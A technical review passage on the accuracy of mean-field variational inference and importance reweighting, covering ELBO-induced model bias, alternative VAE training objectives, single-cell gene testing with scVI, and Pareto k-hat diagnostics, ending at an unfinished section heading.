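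Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove that for some wide networks it selects a very bad one. They consider networks with an odd activation function such as tanh, for which $\phi(-a)=-\phi(a)$, and independent standard Gaussian priors on the weights. As the number of units per layer $M$ grows with the data set fixed, the predictions of the best mean-field $q$ converge to those of the prior. The argument for one hidden layer runs as follows:

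1. The network divides the sum over its $M$ hidden units by $\sqrt M$, so that the prior over functions stays sensible as $M$ grows.
2. Because $q$ treats the weights as independent, the expected output is a sum of products of two averages, one for the output weight and one for the hidden unit. With an odd activation, both averages are zero under the prior, and $q$ can change them only by moving the weights' means away from zero.
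3. The ELBO contains a penalty, the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior, that includes half the squared length of the vector of means. For the best $q$, this penalty stays below a constant that does not depend on $M$.
4. The sum of products therefore stays bounded too, and after division by $\sqrt M$ the expected output goes to zero.

This is a more serious failure than the one in linear regression, where $q$ had the right mean. In an experiment with two observations, at −1 and 1, the fitted mean was within about 0.01 of the prior mean once the network had more than 1,000 units. On two real data sets, the test error increased with width. Coker and colleagues warn that their bounds are too loose to apply to networks of ordinary width. The theorem does not hold for ReLU units, and they construct a data set for which the best $q$ does not return to the prior. However, their ReLU networks still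 fitted the data less well as they became wider.

In a small comparison, Odgers and colleagues trained two mean-field networks, with 16 and 512 units per layer, on the same one-dimensional data. Both networks' means fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network had much wider intervals. Without an exact posterior for either network, it's hard to say how much of the extra width is an error, and they call the evidence preliminary.

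### Does a wrong model make the approximation harmless?

Wang and Blei argue in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that analysts who only want predictions should worry less about variational error and more about the model. Their theorem compares the total variation distance between the predictive densities from $q$ and from the exact posterior with the distance between the exact predictive density and the true distribution of the data. If the model is wrong, the ratio of the first distance to the second tends to zero as the data accumulate.

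The first distance vanishes because $q$ and the exact posterior concentrate on the same parameter value. The second remains because no parameter value reproduces the true distribution.

In the earlier example of estimating two means, the posterior covariance is the running example's matrix divided by $N$. An analyst predicts the sum of the two means plus noise, but assumes a noise variance of 4 when it is really 5. With 100 observations, the predictive standard deviation is 2.009 under the exact posterior and 2.001 under $q$, while the true noise has a standard deviation of 2.236. Correcting the noise variance would improve the prediction about 27 times as much as replacing $q$ with the exact posterior, even though $q$ gives the sum of the means only a tenth of its exact posterior variance.

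Wang and Blei found the same in simulations. They fitted a Poisson model to counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, and a 10-topic model to documents generated from 15 topics. In both cases, the variational approximation $q$ and a long MCMC run predicted about equally well on large data sets.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) reach a compatible conclusion in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. They raise the likelihood to a power, which widens or narrows the posterior, and prove that the choice of power has almost no effect on predictions once the posterior has concentrated, whether or not the model is correct. The power can matter in small samples, and in a coin-tossing model they found that it could still matter with 100 observations.

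So the argument justifies using a mean-field $q$ to predict a single new observation with substantial noise, in a model with few parameters and plenty of data. It does not apply in several common situations.

The theorem covers only predictive densities. Decisions about the parameters themselves, such as whether one mean exceeds another, depend on a posterior variance that is wrong under $q$ by the same factor at every sample size.

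If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are latent variables for a single data point, such as one cell, adding more cells to the data set does not remove the gap between 2.79 and 2.09 in the standard deviation of the noisy sum.

**Totals and averages over many new observations.** In the example with two means, the average of the next $N$ noisy observations has variance $7.8/N$ under the exact posterior and $4.38/N$ under $q$. The nominal 95 per cent interval from $q$ therefore covers the average only 86 per cent of the time. This coverage is the same for every $N$ because the noise in the average shrinks as fast as the uncertainty about the means.

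Wang and Blei keep the number of parameters fixed, so their result doesn't cover models that grow with the data. Coker and colleagues find the opposite result when the network is wide enough relative to the data, and McLatchie and colleagues note that Bayesian neural networks never satisfy their assumptions. Temperature has a strong effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that those networks are far from the regime where posterior variance stops mattering.

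The theorem is about a ratio, and the error in its denominator may also be small when the model is nearly correct. Even a small total variation distance can matter when a rare outcome has a very large loss, as in the follow-up-test example.

In other models, $q$ and the exact posterior do not concentrate on the same parameter value. Frazier, Loaiza-Maya and Martin (2021) show in *Variational Bayes in State Space Models* that, for time series driven by hidden states, approximating those states can make $q$ settle on the wrong parameters, even with unlimited data from a correct model. In their experiments, the resulting forecasts often differed little from exact ones over short evaluation periods, but in some settings the differences became meaningful over longer periods. They conclude that analysts have to check case by case whether predictions remain accurate when the approximation is poor.

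## When the generative model is learned with the same objective

In the time-series models just described, approximating the hidden states led the analyst to the wrong parameters. This can happen whenever an analyst chooses a model's parameters by maximising the ELBO, as is normal when training a VAE. The fitted model then differs from the process that produced the data, which is the second error distinguished earlier and is separate from the error in $q$.

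Regret measures only the loss caused by error in $q$. An analyst who computes the exact posterior of a badly fitted model has no regret in this sense but can still make a bad decision. The full harm is the extra loss under the posterior given by the true parameters, which analysts can calculate only in simulations and worked examples.

### How the ELBO favours models that $q$ can represent

For parameters $\theta$, the largest ELBO that a variational family can reach is

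$$\log p_\theta(x)-\min_q\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)).$$

Maximum likelihood would maximise the first term alone. The second term penalises parameter values whose posteriors the family cannot match, so the estimate moves towards parameters with simpler posteriors. *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models* (Turner and Sahani, 2011) is the usual reference for this bias, and Lopez and colleagues cite it for the expectation that estimates drift towards regions where the bound is tighter. The shift depends on how fast the penalty changes with $\theta$ compared with the log evidence, so a constant penalty would not move the maximum, however large it was.

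The running example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are many data points, each with its own $z_1$, $z_2$ and noisy measurement of their difference. The prior variance is 1.9, as before, and the true noise variance is 0.211. The analyst knows the prior and estimates the noise variance $s$ by maximising the ELBO with a mean-field $q$.

Under the model, a measurement has variance $3.8+s$, and the posterior correlation between $z_1$ and $z_2$ is $\rho=1.9/(1.9+s)$. The divergence of the best mean-field $q$ from the exact posterior is $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$. Subtracting it from the log evidence gives an average ELBO per data point of

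$$\tfrac12\log s-\log(1.9+s)-\frac{4.011}{2(3.8+s)}+\text{constant},$$

where 4.011 is the average squared measurement. This is largest at $s=3.25$, about fifteen times the true noise variance.

| | True noise variance, 0.211 | Noise variance that maximises the ELBO, 3.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average log evidence | −2.11 | −2.18 |
| Reverse KL from $q$ to the exact posterior | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Average ELBO | −2.94 | −2.25 |
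| Posterior correlation | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Exact posterior variance of $z_1$ | 1 | 1.39 |
| Variance of $z_1$ under $q$ | 0.19 | 1.20 |
| Exact posterior variance of $z_1-z_2$ | 0.2 | 1.75 |

Noisier measurements carry less information about the difference, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ are less correlated and an independent $q$ can match them more easily. The log evidence falls by only 0.07, while the divergence falls by 0.76. More data would not help, because each new data point adds its own latent variables and its own penalty, so the two terms grow at the same rate.

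Suppose the analyst discards $q$ and computes the exact posterior under the fitted noise variance. If the measured difference is 2, the estimate of $z_1-z_2$ is 1.08 instead of 1.89. In the control problem, where the controller uses $z_2$ to cancel $z_1$, the best coefficient appears to be −0.37 instead of −0.9. The expected loss under the true parameters is 0.47, compared with 0.19 for the best action and 1 for doing nothing. Exact inference reduces the excess loss, but the remaining 0.28 comes from the fitted model, so no sampler can remove it.

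The two errors can also offset each other. In the fitted model, $q$ is still overconfident about $z_1$, with a variance of 1.20 compared with 1.39 for that model's exact posterior. But the exact posterior variance under the true parameters is 1. If the shop in the stocking example measured a difference of zero, it would order 1,180 units, close to the best order of 1,164. Using $q$ with the correct noise variance, it ordered only 1,072. For this decision, the wrong model happens to cancel most of the error in $q$, but in the control problem the controller using $q$ still does nothing.

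The bias is even stronger when different parameter values fit the data equally well. If the analyst also estimates the prior variance $\tau$, the measurements determine only the total $2\tau+s$. Every pair with the right total has the same log evidence, so maximum likelihood would not favour any of them. Maximising the ELBO selects $\tau=0$ and $s=4.01$, where the latent variables have no effect, all the variation is noise, and $q$ is exact.

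Gaussian process state-space models describe a hidden state that evolves over time according to an unknown function. Cheema proves in *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models* that approximations that treat the function and the states as independent bias the estimated process noise, and that avoiding excessive bias requires a $q$ that keeps their dependence.

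### Four training objectives

One remedy is to learn the parameters from a bound that depends less on $q$. The importance-weighted ELBO (IWELBO) averages $K$ importance weights before taking the logarithm:

$$\text{IWELBO}_K=\mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_K\sim q}\left[\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K w(x,z_k)\right],\qquad w(x,z)=\frac{p_\theta(x,z)}{q(z\mid x)}.$$

The $K$ draws are often called particles. With one particle, the bound is the ordinary ELBO. As $K$ grows, the bound approaches $\log p_\theta(x)$ for any reasonable $q$, so the penalty on posteriors that $q$ approximates poorly shrinks.

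The bound for the parameters and the criterion for $q$ do not have to be the same. Lopez and colleagues compare four combinations:

| Method | Objective for the model's parameters | Objective for $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | ELBO | ELBO, which minimises the reverse KL |
| Importance-weighted autoencoder (IWAE) | IWELBO | IWELBO |
| Wake-wake | IWELBO | Forward KL |
| $\chi$-VAE | IWELBO | Chi-square divergence |

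Wake-wake alternates between the two objectives. The forward KL is an average under the exact posterior, and the method approximates this average by reweighting draws from $q$.

The $\chi$-VAE is Lopez and colleagues' own variant of wake-wake. The chi-square divergence also contains the unknown posterior, but for a fixed model

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w(x,z)^2]=p_\theta(x)^2\left(1+\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)\right),$$

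so minimising the average squared weight minimises the divergence without anybody having to compute the posterior. The divergence can be infinite when $q$ is too narrow, as it is for the reverse-KL fit in the running example. In the digit and gene experiments, Lopez and colleagues therefore give the $\chi$-VAE a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

Their appendix derives the best mean-field Gaussian for two correlated unknowns under each divergence. In the running example, the reverse-KL fit gives each unknown a variance of 0.19, the forward-KL fit gives 1, which is the exact posterior variance, and the chi-square fit gives 1.43. The chi-square fit is therefore wider than the exact posterior even for a single unknown.

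### Wide variational distributions and biased parameters

A wider $q$ helps when its draws are reweighted, because the draws then reach everywhere the exact posterior has mass. It can do harm when the same $q$ is used to learn the generative model's parameters.

The noise variance shows why. With $q$ held fixed, the noise variance that maximises the ELBO is the average squared difference between each measurement and its prediction, plus the variance of $z_1-z_2$ under $q$. One update from the true noise variance gives $0.011+0.2=0.211$ with the exact posterior, so the estimate stays where it should. The same update gives $0.011+0.38=0.39$ with the reverse-KL fit, 2.01 with the forward-KL fit and 2.88 with the chi-square fit. The last two are so high because an independent $q$ with large variances greatly overstates the variance of $z_1-z_2$. Refitting $q$ and repeating the update raises the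 reverse-KL estimate to 3.25 and the forward-KL estimate to 3.89.

Lopez and colleagues make the same argument from the reverse KL formula. For a Gaussian posterior with covariance $\Sigma(\theta)$ and a fixed $q$ with covariance $D$, the divergence contains the term $\tfrac12\text{tr}(\Sigma(\theta)^{-1}D)$. A larger $D$ makes this term more sensitive to $\theta$, so the penalty can distort the estimate more.

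They checked the effect with more than one particle in a two-dimensional version of probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), a linear model with Gaussian latent variables and Gaussian noise. One parameter, $\lambda$, controlled both the noise variance and some of the weights, and its true value was 0.82. They fitted each $q$ at $\lambda=0$, held it fixed, and then found the $\lambda$ that maximized the five-particle IWELBO. The estimates from the wake-wake and $\chi$-VAE distributions were more biased than those from the narrower VAE and IWAE distributions. This result is limited evidence because it comes from a single starting value in a small model, but it agrees with the calculation above.

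So there is no reason to expect the same $q$ to be best for both learning the model and computing posterior expectations afterwards. A narrow $q$ may be better for learning, and a wide one for computing the expectations.

### Choosing a model first and proposals second

Lopez and colleagues turn this into a three-step procedure:

1. Train the model under several of the four objectives and keep the version with the highest IWELBO on held-out data, calculated with many particles. (They use 10,000 draws.) The ordinary ELBO would be a poor criterion, because it again penalises models whose posteriors $q$ cannot match.
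2. Freeze the chosen model and fit several new variational distributions to it, each under a different objective.
3. Use these distributions together as proposals for importance sampling, and choose the action with the least estimated expected loss.

The last step uses multiple importance sampling. The analyst draws from all the proposals and weights each draw by $p_\theta(x,z)$ divided by the density of their mixture. A posterior expectation is then estimated by

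$$\frac{\sum_i w(x,z_i)f(z_i)}{\sum_i w(x,z_i)}.$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the unknown $p_\theta(x)$. A mixture can cover a region that one of its components misses. In the PCA experiment, the mixture weighted the IWAE, wake-wake and $\chi$-VAE proposals and the prior equally.

The first step is meant to improve the model, and the other two to improve inference under it. Reweighting moves the draws towards the exact posterior of the frozen model, so if the first step selects a bad model, the last step will estimate the wrong posterior accurately. The extra computing time is moderate. In the PCA experiment, training one VAE took 12 seconds, and the first two steps together took 53.

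### Probabilistic PCA

For their first full experiment, Lopez and colleagues simulated 1,000 data points from a larger probabilistic PCA model and used 80 per cent for training. They fixed the matrix that maps $z$ to $x$ and learned only the noise variances, the same kind of parameter as in the running example. The exact posterior is Gaussian, but its latent variables are usually correlated, so a mean-field $q$ cannot match it. They estimated the probability that the first latent variable exceeds a threshold and scored the estimates by their mean absolute error.

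| | VAE | IWAE | Wake-wake | $\chi$-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out log-likelihood, 5 particles | −17.65 | −16.91 | −16.93 | −16.92 |
| Error in the probability, 5 particles | 0.103 | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.030 |
| Held-out log-likelihood, 200 particles | −17.22 | −16.93 | −16.92 | −17.28 |
| Error in the probability, 200 particles | 0.062 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.073 |

(An appendix prints the VAE's first error as 1.03, but two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.)

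With five particles, the VAE's error is more than three times the $\chi$-VAE's. The log-likelihoods have exact formulas here, so the VAE's lower value reflects a worse model rather than a loose bound. The VAE's plug-in estimates are also about as accurate as its reweighted ones. This is expected if the fitted model causes most of the error, since reweighting corrects only the error in $q$.

The results with 200 particles complicate this reading. The $\chi$-VAE goes from the lowest error to the highest, which Lopez and colleagues call intriguing but do not explain. Wake-wake becomes the best method on both measures. IWAE's model gets slightly worse, a known effect of using many particles.

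The VAE also improves with more draws, even though averaging them leaves the ELBO unchanged and only makes its gradient less noisy. Some of the error of 0.103 therefore probably came from imperfect optimisation rather than the objective. Results from two training techniques designed to prevent posterior collapse also suggest this. One varies the weight of the KL penalty in cycles, and the other gives the encoder extra updates so that it keeps up with the decoder. Without changing the variational family, they lowered the VAE's error at five particles to 0.050 and 0.057, both still larger than the error under any of the other three objectives.

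Lopez and colleagues then held each fitted model fixed and tried different proposals with it. With five particles, the full procedure, using IWAE's model and the mixture of proposals, had significantly lower error than any method that used a single objective throughout. With 200 particles, wake-wake's model with the mixture was best. Selecting the model by IWELBO adapted the choice to the number of particles, which always preferring the same objective would not have done.

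### Rejecting the nines

The second experiment tested a decision on real images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Lopez and colleagues split the set in half and gave the model 1,500 labelled training images of the digits 0 to 8. All the nines were unlabelled, and the model had only nine classes. For each test image, the model could name a digit or decline to answer, and declining was the correct response to a nine.

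If a wrong label incurs a loss of 1 and declining incurs a loss of $r$, the Bayes action is to decline whenever the most probable class has probability below $1-r$, so the decision depends on the model's confidence as well as its top class. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) for detecting nines, which summarises performance over all thresholds. About a tenth of the images are nines, so a random ranking would score about 0.10 and a perfect one would score 1.

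| | VAE | IWAE | Wake-wake | $\chi$-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWELBO | −104.74 | −101.92 | −102.82 | −105.29 |
| AUPRC for the nines | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Wake-wake did worse than the VAE, even though its objective for $q$, the forward KL, grows without limit as the classifier's probability for a possible class approaches zero. Lopez and colleagues had presented both wake-wake and the $\chi$-VAE as possible remedies for overconfidence, but only the $\chi$-VAE improved the result. A better model, as measured by IWELBO, did not guarantee better decisions either. Wake-wake had the second-best IWELBO and the lowest AUPRC, while the $\chi$-VAE had the worst IWELBO and nearly the highest AUPRC.

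All these scores come from plug-in estimates. Importance sampling failed on this model, with an accuracy of around 60 per cent on ordinary digits, compared with 95 to 97 per cent for the plug-in classifier. The k-hat values, which estimate how heavy the tail of the importance weights is, were about 1 or higher for every method, a sign that the weights were unreliable. The comparison was also uneven, because the plug-in estimate uses the encoder's classifier, which was trained on the labels, and the importance-sampling estimate does not.

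Lopez and colleagues also held the model fixed and changed only the variational distribution. They found that using the $\chi$-VAE's distribution or a combination of several led to better decisions, and that IWAE's model with the combination was best overall. Since the experiment's results are plug-in estimates, the combination presumably averages the class probabilities without reweighting them. If so, the result supports using several encoders but does not test the last step of the procedure as described.

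It is also unclear how well the exact posterior would have done. The nine classes must share all the probability, so a 9 that looks much like a 4 could receive a confident label even under exact inference. Since the exact posterior was unavailable, the AUPRC measures whether an approximation is useful for this task, not how close it is to the exact posterior.

### Testing genes in simulated cells

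The third experiment returns to scVI, the VAE for single-cell gene expression. The question for each gene is whether its level differs between two cells by at least a chosen amount:

$$\left|\log\frac{h_a}{h_b}\right|\ge\delta,$$

where $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the gene's expression levels in the two cells. A biologist usually wants a list of such genes in which no more than, say, 5 per cent are false discoveries. If $p_g$ is the posterior probability that gene $g$ differs, the expected proportion of false discoveries in a list is the average of $1-p_g$ over the genes in it. The rule ranks the genes and makes the list as long as possible while this average stays below the target.

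An overconfident $q$ makes the list too long. In the earlier treatment example, the probability that $z_1>-1$ was 0.84 under the exact posterior and 0.99 under $q$. If every gene on a list had those probabilities, the biologist would expect about 1 per cent of the list to be false, when the expected share under the exact posterior would be 16 per cent.

The true proportion of false discoveries is unknown in real data, so Lopez and colleagues simulated counts for 100 genes from a Poisson log-normal model, the same kind as in the one-gene example. They fitted scVI under each objective and compared the expected proportion with the true one.

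| | VAE | IWAE | Wake-wake | $\chi$-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out log evidence, estimated | −380.42 | −372.86 | −372.78 | −371.69 |
| Error in the false discovery rate | 5.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

The unit of the error is not stated. It is probably percentage points, because the error is greater than 1 and two proportions can differ by at most 1.

The paper's most informative comparison replaced $q$ altogether with annealed importance sampling, which needs no encoder. This method moves draws from the prior through a series of intermediate distributions towards the exact posterior and weights each draw. Lopez and colleagues ran it with 500 steps and 100 draws on each fitted model. On the VAE's model, the false-discovery error remained large, as it did with every other proposal they tried, and the plug-in estimate was worse still. So $q$ contributed to the error, but replacing it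 was not enough to correct the results from the VAE's model.

Annealed importance sampling gives estimates of the log evidence that agree with the IWELBO to two decimal places for all four models. Both methods tend to underestimate the log evidence when they work badly, so this close agreement suggests that both were accurate, although it doesn't prove that every posterior probability was accurate.

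The choice of model class does not explain the failure either. scVI models counts with a zero-inflated negative binomial distribution, not the Poisson log-normal that generated them, so even perfect training would have left some mismatch. But all four methods used the same model class, and three had errors of about 0.5 or less. The class therefore contained models good enough for this task, but training with the ELBO did not produce one.

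It is harder to establish whether the ELBO's preference for simple posteriors was the reason. A VAE can also learn a poor model because the optimiser stops early or the encoder lags behind the decoder, and the PCA results suggest that such problems were present there. Separating these causes would require training the VAE's model to a verified optimum, or using a richer $q$ with the same objective. The $\chi$-VAE's advantage is also hard to attribute, because the $\chi$-VAE differed from the VAE in both its objective and its use of a Student's t distribution.

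The $\chi$-VAE's model with the mixture of proposals had the lowest error, lower than annealed importance sampling on the same model. If the annealed draws had represented the exact posterior perfectly, the mixture could not have been closer to it. Either 100 draws were too few, or the remaining error in the mixture happened to offset some of the model's error, as in the stocking example.

The paper's main text describes simulated data with five cell types and 10,000 cells, while its appendix describes two cell states and 1,000 cells. With a fifth held out for testing, the network would have had either 8,000 or 800 training cells, which could change how well each objective learns the model. The reported quality of the gene ranking from the VAE's model also differs, with an AUPRC of 0.85 in the main text and 0.94 in the appendix. The other models scored above 0.95. The large gap in false-discovery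 error probably does not depend on these details, but the paper does not make clear which data set produced it.

The fitted model was also a modified scVI. The original gives each cell a latent library size, whose posterior variance could become so large that the importance weights were numerically unstable. Lopez and colleagues replaced this variable with the cell's total count, treated as fixed. This made reweighting possible but removed uncertainty about library size from every result.

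### Gene testing in current software

The testing procedure in current scVI software has moved some way toward these results. *Differential Expression*, the guide to gene testing in scvi-tools, the library that includes scVI, recommends testing whether a change exceeds a threshold $\delta$ and selecting genes by their expected proportion of false discoveries, much as in the simulation. It also lists importance sampling as an option for estimating expression levels.

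The library added an importance-sampling procedure for gene testing in version 1.0.0, in June 2023, according to scvi-tools' *Release notes*. The threshold test became the default only in version 1.3.0, in February 2025. For that release scvi-tools also corrected the small constants added to expression levels before taking logarithms, which keep genes with almost no expression from showing enormous relative changes. The entry cites an equation from a 2023 paper in *PNAS* by Boyeau and colleagues. (Pierre Boyeau was also one of the researchers behind the 2020 experiments.)

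These are separate settings, and users have confused them. In the forum thread *Understanding `differential_expression()` and lvm-DE*, a user asks how to turn on lvm-DE, a method for testing differential expression with latent variable models. The reply explains that the threshold mode activates it, while `weights="importance"` changes how the software draws the expression levels. The user reports that the second setting changes the results a lot. One user's experience shows that the choice can matter on real data, but not which results were more accurate.

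In the simulation, the VAE's model gave poor error rates under every proposal, so importance weighting does not prevent this failure. To avoid it, an analyst would have to train the model with a different objective or compare several trained models, as in the first step of Lopez and colleagues' procedure.

The software also compares groups of cells, whereas the simulation compares single pairs. It represents each group by a mixture of its cells' distributions, which partly hides an overconfident $q$. Suppose the posterior means in a group have variance 1, and each cell's exact posterior variance is also 1. The exact mixture then has variance 2. With a variance of 0.19 per cell, as in the running example, the mixture has variance 1.19, which is 60 per cent of the correct value, compared with 19 per cent for a single cell. But the mixture's variance includes real differences between cells,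 so it doesn't shrink as the group grows and doesn't measure uncertainty about the group's average.

Researchers use these methods to draw biological conclusions. *Transcriptional Patterns in Stages of Alzheimer's Disease Are Cell-Type–Specific and Partially Converge*, for example, applied lvm-DE with scVI 1.0.4 to identify genes whose expression changes in particular types of brain cell. In such studies, cells from the same patient are not independent. *Scalable, fast and accurate differential gene expression testing from millions of cells* addresses this problem with a Bayesian framework that treats patients, not cells, as the independent units. The framework uses variational inference to separate differences between people from real differences in expression, and can analyse more than 10 million cells.

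## What importance weights reveal

After training a model, an analyst still has to check whether $q$ is close enough to the exact posterior to use. The analyst cannot tell this from the ELBO alone, because it equals $\log p(x)$ minus the reverse KL, and both terms are unknown.

In the running example, where the measured difference is zero, $\log p(x)$ is −1.61 and the divergence of the mean-field fit is 0.83, so the ELBO is −2.44. If the measured difference were instead 2.58 and the analyst used the exact posterior, the log evidence would be −2.44 and the divergence zero, so the ELBO would again be −2.44. The same ELBO can therefore come from an exact $q$ or from one that underestimates each variance by 81 per cent. Recording the measurement in millimetres instead of centimetres also subtracts $\log 10 = 2.30$ from the ELBO without changing how well $q$ fits the posterior.

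Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, call the ELBO "next to useless" for judging the fit. It can still rank two approximations if both target the same model and data and the software keeps every constant. The $q$ with the higher ELBO is then closer to the posterior, though neither may be close. The paper therefore goes too far when it calls comparing the ELBOs of two approximations meaningless on the grounds that an unknown constant changes with the parametrisation.

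### From weights to a tail index

Because $p(x,z)=p(x)\,p(z\mid x)$, the importance weight of a draw can be written as

$$w(x,z)=p(x)\,\frac{p(z\mid x)}{q(z\mid x)}.$$

If $q$ is exact, every weight equals $p(x)$. Otherwise the weights vary, and an analyst can use the variation to learn about the error in $q$ without knowing $p(x)$. The average weight under $q$ is $p(x)$ and the average log weight is the ELBO, so the analyst could estimate the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior as the log of the average weight minus the average log weight. But when $q$ is too narrow, the average weight depends heavily on a few very large weights that a sample will probably not contain.

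Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, look at the tail of the weights instead, and Yao and colleagues apply their method to variational inference. It has four steps:

1. Draw $S$ values from $q$ and compute their weights.
2. Keep the $M$ largest, where $M$ is the smaller of $0.2S$ and $3\sqrt S$, rounded down. With 4,000 draws, $M$ is 189.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. Above a cutoff $u$, with scale $\sigma$ and shape $k$, its density is
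$$\frac1\sigma\left(1+k\,\frac{y-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k-1}.$$
4. Report the estimated shape, k-hat.

For positive $k$, the probability of a weight above $y$ falls roughly like $y^{-1/k}$, so the weights have finite moments only up to order $1/k$. Their variance is finite if $k<0.5$. The true $k$ cannot exceed 1, because the average weight is $p(x)$, which is finite. The estimate, k-hat, can exceed 1 in a finite sample. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change $k$, so the analyst can estimate $k$ without knowing $p(x)$.

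Yao and colleagues consider $q$ close enough to the exact posterior if k-hat is below 0.5, and imperfect but still useful between 0.5 and 0.7. Above 0.7 they recommend improving the approximation or switching to MCMC. The published version of the method, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, makes the upper threshold depend on the number of draws:

$$\hat k<\min\left(1-\frac{1}{\log_{10}S},\;0.7\right).$$

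This gives 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 from about 2,150 upwards. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses the revised rule.

When $k$ is between 0.5 and 1, the error of the average weight shrinks like $S^{k-1}$, and the formula $1-1/\log_{10}S$ gives the $k$ at which this factor equals one tenth. The cap of 0.7 reflects how quickly the number of draws needed rises with $k$. Halving the error takes four times as many draws when $k$ is below 0.5, ten times as many at 0.7, and about a thousand times as many at 0.9.

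### The tail index in the running example

For the best mean-field $q$, each unknown has variance 0.19, so $u_1=z_1/\sqrt{0.19}$ and $u_2=z_2/\sqrt{0.19}$ are independent standard Gaussians under $q$. The squared terms in the two log densities cancel, leaving

$$\log w=\log p(x)+\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)+\rho\,u_1u_2,\qquad \rho=0.9.$$

The moment of order $s$ therefore depends on

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[e^{s\rho u_1u_2}\right]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-s^2\rho^2}},$$

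which is finite only if $s<1/\rho$. The tail index is therefore $\rho$ itself, or 0.9. The weights have finite variance only when the correlation is below 0.5, and a correlation above 0.7 already puts $k$ over the usual threshold.

More generally, if $q$ and the exact posterior are Gaussians with the same mean, $k$ is 1 minus the smallest ratio of variance under $q$ to exact variance across all linear combinations of the unknowns, provided that ratio is below 1. Here the sum $z_1+z_2$ has the smallest ratio, with a variance of 0.38 under $q$ instead of 3.8. A large $k$ therefore reflects the combination about which $q$ is most overconfident. For $z_1$ alone, $k$ is 0.81, consistent with Yao and colleagues' proof that $k$ for a single unknown never exceeds the joint $k$.

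With $k=0.9$, adding draws improves estimates very slowly. Each region's share of the average weight equals its exact posterior probability. About 30 per cent of the exact posterior lies where the weights are so large that $q$ produces one only once in 1,000 draws, and 16 per cent lies where $q$ produces one only once in 100,000 draws.

An analyst would see an estimate of $k$, k-hat, rather than the true value of 0.9. With 4,000 draws, k-hat would probably be nearer 0.8, because the tail approaches its limiting shape slowly. The fit uses 189 weights, so the standard error is a little over 0.1, and k-hat could occasionally fall below the threshold of 0.7. More draws are worthwhile when k-hat is close to that threshold.

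### How many draws reweighting needs

Lopez and colleagues prove a result that connects the variance of $q$ to the number of draws. Let the exact posterior be Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, let $q$ be Gaussian with diagonal covariance $D$, and define

$$A=\Sigma^{1/2}D^{-1}\Sigma^{1/2}-I,\qquad \gamma=\max(1,\,4\|A\|_2),$$

where $\|A\|_2$, the spectral norm, is the largest absolute eigenvalue of $A$. Suppose the posterior average of $f(z)^2$ is at most $\kappa$, and the analyst takes $n=\beta\,e^{\text{KL}(p\|q)}$ draws. If $\beta$ is large enough, the reweighted estimate $\hat Q$ of the posterior expectation $Q$ satisfies

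$$P\left(|\hat Q-Q|\ge\frac{2\sqrt{3\kappa}}{\beta^{1/(8\gamma)}-\sqrt3}\right)\le\frac{\sqrt3}{\beta^{1/(8\gamma)}}.$$

(The condition on $\beta$ appears in print as $\beta>\log t^*$, where $t^*$ is a constant from a lemma. The proof sets $t=\log\beta$ and needs $t>t^*$, so the condition should be $\log\beta>t^*$.)

The lemma bounds how far $\log\big(p(z\mid x)/q(z\mid x)\big)$ falls from its mean when $z$ is drawn from the exact posterior. The mean is the forward KL, and for large $t$ the probability of a deviation of at least $t$ is at most $e^{-t/(8\|A\|_2)}$. Lopez and colleagues then use a general theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis to show that the number of draws must be of the order of $e^{\text{KL}(p\|q)}$, plus a margin that depends on these deviations.

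For a single unknown with exact variance $\sigma^2$ and fitted variance $d$, the norm is $|\sigma^2/d-1|$. It equals 1 if $q$ has half the right variance and 0.5 if $q$ has twice the right variance. It grows without limit as $d$ goes to zero but stays below 1 when $d$ is too large, so by this measure underestimating the variance is worse than overestimating it. The next table compares the three mean-field fits to the running example.

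| Divergence minimised | Variance of each unknown | Tail index $k$ | $\lVert A\rVert_2$ | $e^{\text{KL}(p\Vert q)}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.19 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 31 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 2.3 |
| Chi-square | 1.43 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 2.4 |

The theorem is far too pessimistic to guide the choice of how many draws to take. Its bound on the probability falls below 1 only after about 17 million draws for the forward-KL fit, and after more than $10^{70}$ for the reverse-KL fit. A second bound in the same paper is more practical when the weights have finite variance. For functions between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the reweighted estimate is at most $4(1+\chi^2)/n$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-square divergence and $n$ is the number of draws. (Lopez and colleagues leave out the 1, but it is needed because even draws from the exact posterior, for which $\chi^2$ is 0,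 have some simulation noise.) This bound is 0.021 for 1,000 draws from the forward-KL fit, but infinite for the reverse-KL fit however many draws are taken.

A wide $q$ can also cause problems. Vehtari and colleagues warn that importance sampling can fail in high dimensions even when the weights have finite variance. With 100 independent unknowns and a $q$ that has twice the right variance for each, the weights are bounded, but their variance is about 1.8 million times the square of their average, so a few draws dominate any sample of ordinary size. The factor $e^{\text{KL}(p\|q)}$ is about 16,000 here. It would be 4.6 million if $q$ had half the right variance for each unknown, so making $q$ too narrow is still the worse error.

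### A low k-hat with a bad decision

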